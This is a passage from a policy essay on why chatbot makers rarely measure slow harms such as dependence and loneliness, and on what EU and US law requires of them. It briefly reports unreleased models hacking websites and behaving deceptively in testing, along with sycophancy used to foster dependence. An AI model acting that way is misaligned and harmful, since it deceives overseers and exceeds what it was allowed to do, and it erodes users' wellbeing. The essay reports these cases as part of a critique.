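Much of social media is public, so outside researchers can find and count at least some of the harmful posts, but usually only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor asked how many people use chatbots to diagnose themselves and how often the answers are wrong, and replied, "We don't know." They wrote this while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, and companies have published more since. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative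 AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) add that even users may not see the profile a company has stored about them or the objective that guides the replies.

Researchers outside the companies often have to rely on transcripts that users give them, as Steven Adler did with Allan Brooks's. Such transcripts can't show how common a harm is or whether a different version of the AI would have prevented it.

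The companies have published some of what they know, though no law required it. OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, and worked with MIT on studies of emotional use. Anthropic reported that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could mislead or disempower them, an unflattering finding for a company that collects ratings itself. Some results are reassuring. Li and colleagues note that the updated report on the month-long ChatGPT trial found no significant effect of the assigned voice or topic.

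But a company that publishes voluntarily also decides what to leave out. Suppose it runs ten studies, four of which find harm, and publishes the six reassuring ones and only one of the four. The public sees harm in one study out of seven instead of four out of ten, and nobody outside the company could tell that any studies were left out.

### Growth targets and competitors

The growth goal in OpenAI's October 2025 memo gave the product team less than three months to meet it. If a change made in October for that goal caused dependence after six months, the harm would appear in April. By then managers would have judged the team's work, and the team would probably have released another version or two. By contrast, if a safer version drove users away, the team would see the loss within days.

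A company may also fear losing users to competitors if it acts alone. Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 attorneys general, over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram, addresses this fear. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion, but that roughly $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. If they do, Meta must also tighten its limits on how long and how late teenagers can use its apps.

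### What can happen to a finding of harm

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on "Project Mercury", a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). US school districts that are suing Meta allege in the filings that the company ended the research instead of publishing it.

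MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* quotes a researcher who wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee compared keeping quiet to the tobacco industry's conduct. Information for Practice's *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the filings also allege Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

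Meta says the study's method was flawed. LegalReader quotes a company spokesman who called the study a pilot, meant to find out whether researchers could overcome *expectation effects*, in which people feel better because they expect a break from Facebook to help. He said the study ended because it failed to overcome them. This is a real difficulty, and Zhao and colleagues faced it too in their two-week ban on AI assistants. But they published their results and disclosed the weakness, and Meta could have done the same.

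Whatever Meta's reasons were, a cautious lawyer could draw an unhelpful lesson from the case. An internal study that found harm became evidence in court five years later, so the lawyer might advise a company not to run such studies, since it would then have no findings to hand over.

A company that doesn't look for slow harms also runs a legal risk. On 14 October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety. Most of their examples involve physical danger, such as encouraging suicide or giving bad medical advice. But the states also mention harm to critical thinking, and they treat sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI tries to make users dependent. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will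 keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

If a company says its product is safe but has no long-term evidence, its opponents can use the lack of evidence against it. The company can respond by gathering the evidence or, at much lower cost, by saying nothing about long-term effects.

### Harms that no team owns

Li and colleagues argue that companies find it easier to reproduce a failure with a clear record, and assign it to a team, than to deal with a concern that takes months to observe. They did not survey any companies, but their argument fits how OpenAI quickly withdrew the blatantly sycophantic April 2025 update but responded unhelpfully when Brooks reported harm.

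Someone harmed over six months would have used two or three versions of GPT-4o, so the people who worked on any one version could reasonably blame the others. A company could avoid this by making one team responsible for an outcome across versions, such as loneliness among people who have used the product for six months.

### What European law requires

No measure in force or under discussion in December 2026 explicitly requires a company to follow its users for six months, though some could lead a company or researcher to do so.

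| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | High-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 | High-risk systems, which don't include general chatbots |
| EU Digital Services Act | ChatGPT's extra duties start by January 2027 | ChatGPT's search function, and possibly its chat function |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots, with extra rules for minors |
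| US Federal Trade Commission study | Report expected in 2027 | Seven companies, mainly their effects on children and teenagers |
| US Senate bill on companion chatbots | Approved in committee in April 2026 | Minors |

Article 72 of the EU AI Act comes closest to how drugs are monitored. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform "throughout their lifetime" (official text, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 72*). Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main rules for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products,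 which include medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

Ruth's chatbot is on neither list, so Article 72 wouldn't require anyone to look for what happened to her. Where the article does apply, the monitoring covers a long enough period but may focus on the wrong outcome, because its purpose is to check that a system still meets the Act's requirements, such as accuracy and human oversight.

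The maker of the colonoscopy AI, for example, could record for years how many growths doctors find with the system on and never check how many they find with it off. Or the maker could reason that human oversight depends on the doctors' own skill, and test that skill too. The European Commission has to publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, and could settle the matter by including effects on the people who use a system.

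The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, applies to ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start assessing and reducing systemic risks, including negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. The DSA requires a new assessment at least once a year.

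It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million Europeans who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its user base. The Commission set a precedent for a narrow reading when it designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. On a broad reading, the chat function is a "related system" of the search engine, so OpenAI has to assess the risks of chat too. The narrow reading could cover Ruth's recipe search but not her evening conversations.

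Even so, the DSA is the law most likely to help someone find an effect that takes six months to appear. Article 40 lets vetted researchers request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A team could request data from OpenAI on how people's use had changed over six months and, with their consent, survey them about loneliness. Article 40 also gives a wider group of researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but that is of little use when the conversations are private.

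The weakness is that someone outside the company has to think of the question. OpenAI's own yearly assessment could rely entirely on tests of single replies, because the DSA doesn't specify how long a company must follow its users.

### What American law requires

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship over many interactions, but most of the duties it imposes concern single conversations. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When a company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

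A teenager who talks to an AI companion for two hours every evening would never see the three-hour reminder. The yearly figure for crisis referrals is also hard to interpret, because a fall could mean that fewer people were in crisis or that the company had become worse at noticing them. The law lets injured users sue, which gives companies some reason to care about slow harm, but it doesn't require them to measure it.

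Other states have similar priorities. MLex (2026), a legal news service, reports that more than 35 states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots to keep them from encouraging self-harm or sexual content.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they "measure, test, and monitor for negative impacts before and after deployment" and how they make money from engagement. The inquiry concentrates on children and teenagers. In February 2026, the senators who lead the Senate's Special Committee on Aging wrote to the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, about the safety of older and disabled people who use chatbots (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026).

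The FTC is using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. The study could reveal that a company has never looked for effects after six months, but it can't make the company start. Ferguson told MLex that such studies usually take about five years, but he expects to publish this one "sometime next year" (2027) because he doesn't want to describe an industry that has already changed. He also wants to understand the market before he takes companies to court.

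The FTC moved faster when the problem was acute. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which can lead to litigation. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the subpoenas followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. They also ask for marketing materials, so the FTC could use them to examine claims about safety in everyday use.

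Congress has concentrated on children and on catastrophes. The bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved in April 2026 would protect children and teenagers from slow harm by keeping them off companion chatbots, but it wouldn't help adults like Ruth or require anyone to measure the harm. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require the government to test the most advanced models, mainly for risks such as loss of control, weapons and threats to critical infrastructure. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

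### Public reports and independent access

Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would explain how it defines and detects the problem, how often users encounter it, what it does to prevent it and how well that works. The company could limit the cost by analysing a sample of conversations, using software to pick out likely cases and experts to judge them.

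A company needs a larger sample to measure a rarer problem. To estimate a rate of 1 in 100 to within a tenth of its value, it needs about 38,000 conversations. For a rate of 1 in 1,300, which Sharma and colleagues found for severe potential for false beliefs, it needs about 500,000. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million, so a sample of that size is still feasible.

A larger sample of conversations wouldn't be enough to reveal slow harms, because Ruth's conversations contain no harmful output to count. The reports would also have to describe people. A company could publish the share of new users who came to use the chatbot mainly for companionship within six months. It could also publish how a random sample of new users answered the same questions about loneliness at the start and end of that period.

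Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to resist because of the expense, the legal and reputational risk, and the fear that competitors will learn what people use chatbots for. They argue that secrecy will also damage a company's reputation once people expect such reports, and that lawmakers should require the reports if companies refuse. After Project Mercury, the legal risk looks harder to overcome than they suggest. Requiring every company to publish the same figures would reduce that risk somewhat, because no company would stand out for having looked for harms.

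The Meta settlement shows how much access an outsider can get. An independent auditor, whom Meta and a committee of attorneys general must both approve, will be able to examine raw data and internal documents and question staff. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The auditor's job is to check that Meta carries out the settlement, a narrower task than searching for new harms. Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

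### How much evidence should a company need?

Li and colleagues propose that the evidence should be "proportionate to the role being offered". A tool for a single task, such as converting a spreadsheet, could pass on output tests alone. A product meant for companionship or recurring personal advice would need evidence about sustained use. Its maker would state which outputs and patterns of use it had tested, on whom, with which memory settings and for how long. A company that had followed people for only three weeks could not make claims about six months of use.

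It is hard to decide what role a product has. Ruth's chatbot offered her recipes, and its maker may never have called it a companion. If the standard depended only on how companies advertise their products, they could avoid it by calling every product a general assistant. It should also depend on how people use the product, which the company can see in its logs.

Li and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products. They answer that the effort put into studies should match the claim and the plausible harm, and that companies can test reversible safeguards while stronger evidence comes in. They don't ask for proof that a product is free of every long-term harm.

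The earlier worked example, in which an update's hidden cost grows every week, shows when this answer works. The table compares that update with one that has the same benefit of 2 units a week and no hidden cost, and gives the total effect on each user over a year:

| Policy | Harmless update | Harmful update |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and never check | +104 | -234 |
| Test on a small group for six months, then launch only if safe | +52 | 0 |
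| Launch, keep a holdout group, and withdraw after six months if harmful | +104 | -32.5 |

This is a reasonable objection to the second policy. Each user loses 52 units to the delay whenever the update is harmless, so waiting beats an unchecked launch only if more than about 18% of updates are harmful. The third policy avoids the delay and most of the damage, so waiting beats it only if more than about 62% of updates are harmful.

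That calculation assumes the harm ends when the company withdraws the update. If the user's lost skill never returns, the loss under the third policy grows from 32.5 units to about 202, and waiting becomes the better choice once about 21% of updates are harmful. A company can therefore reasonably launch first and measure later when people are likely to recover, as they might from a habit of asking a chatbot for recipes. Launching first is much harder to justify when the possible harm is a psychotic episode or a broken marriage.

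Small companies would find it harder to afford these studies. Paying 10,000 people $10 for each of three surveys would cost $300,000, which is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up with 20,000 users. Yet a small companion app may have the most attached users. A regulator could let small companies pool their studies, or fund the research through a levy on the whole industry.
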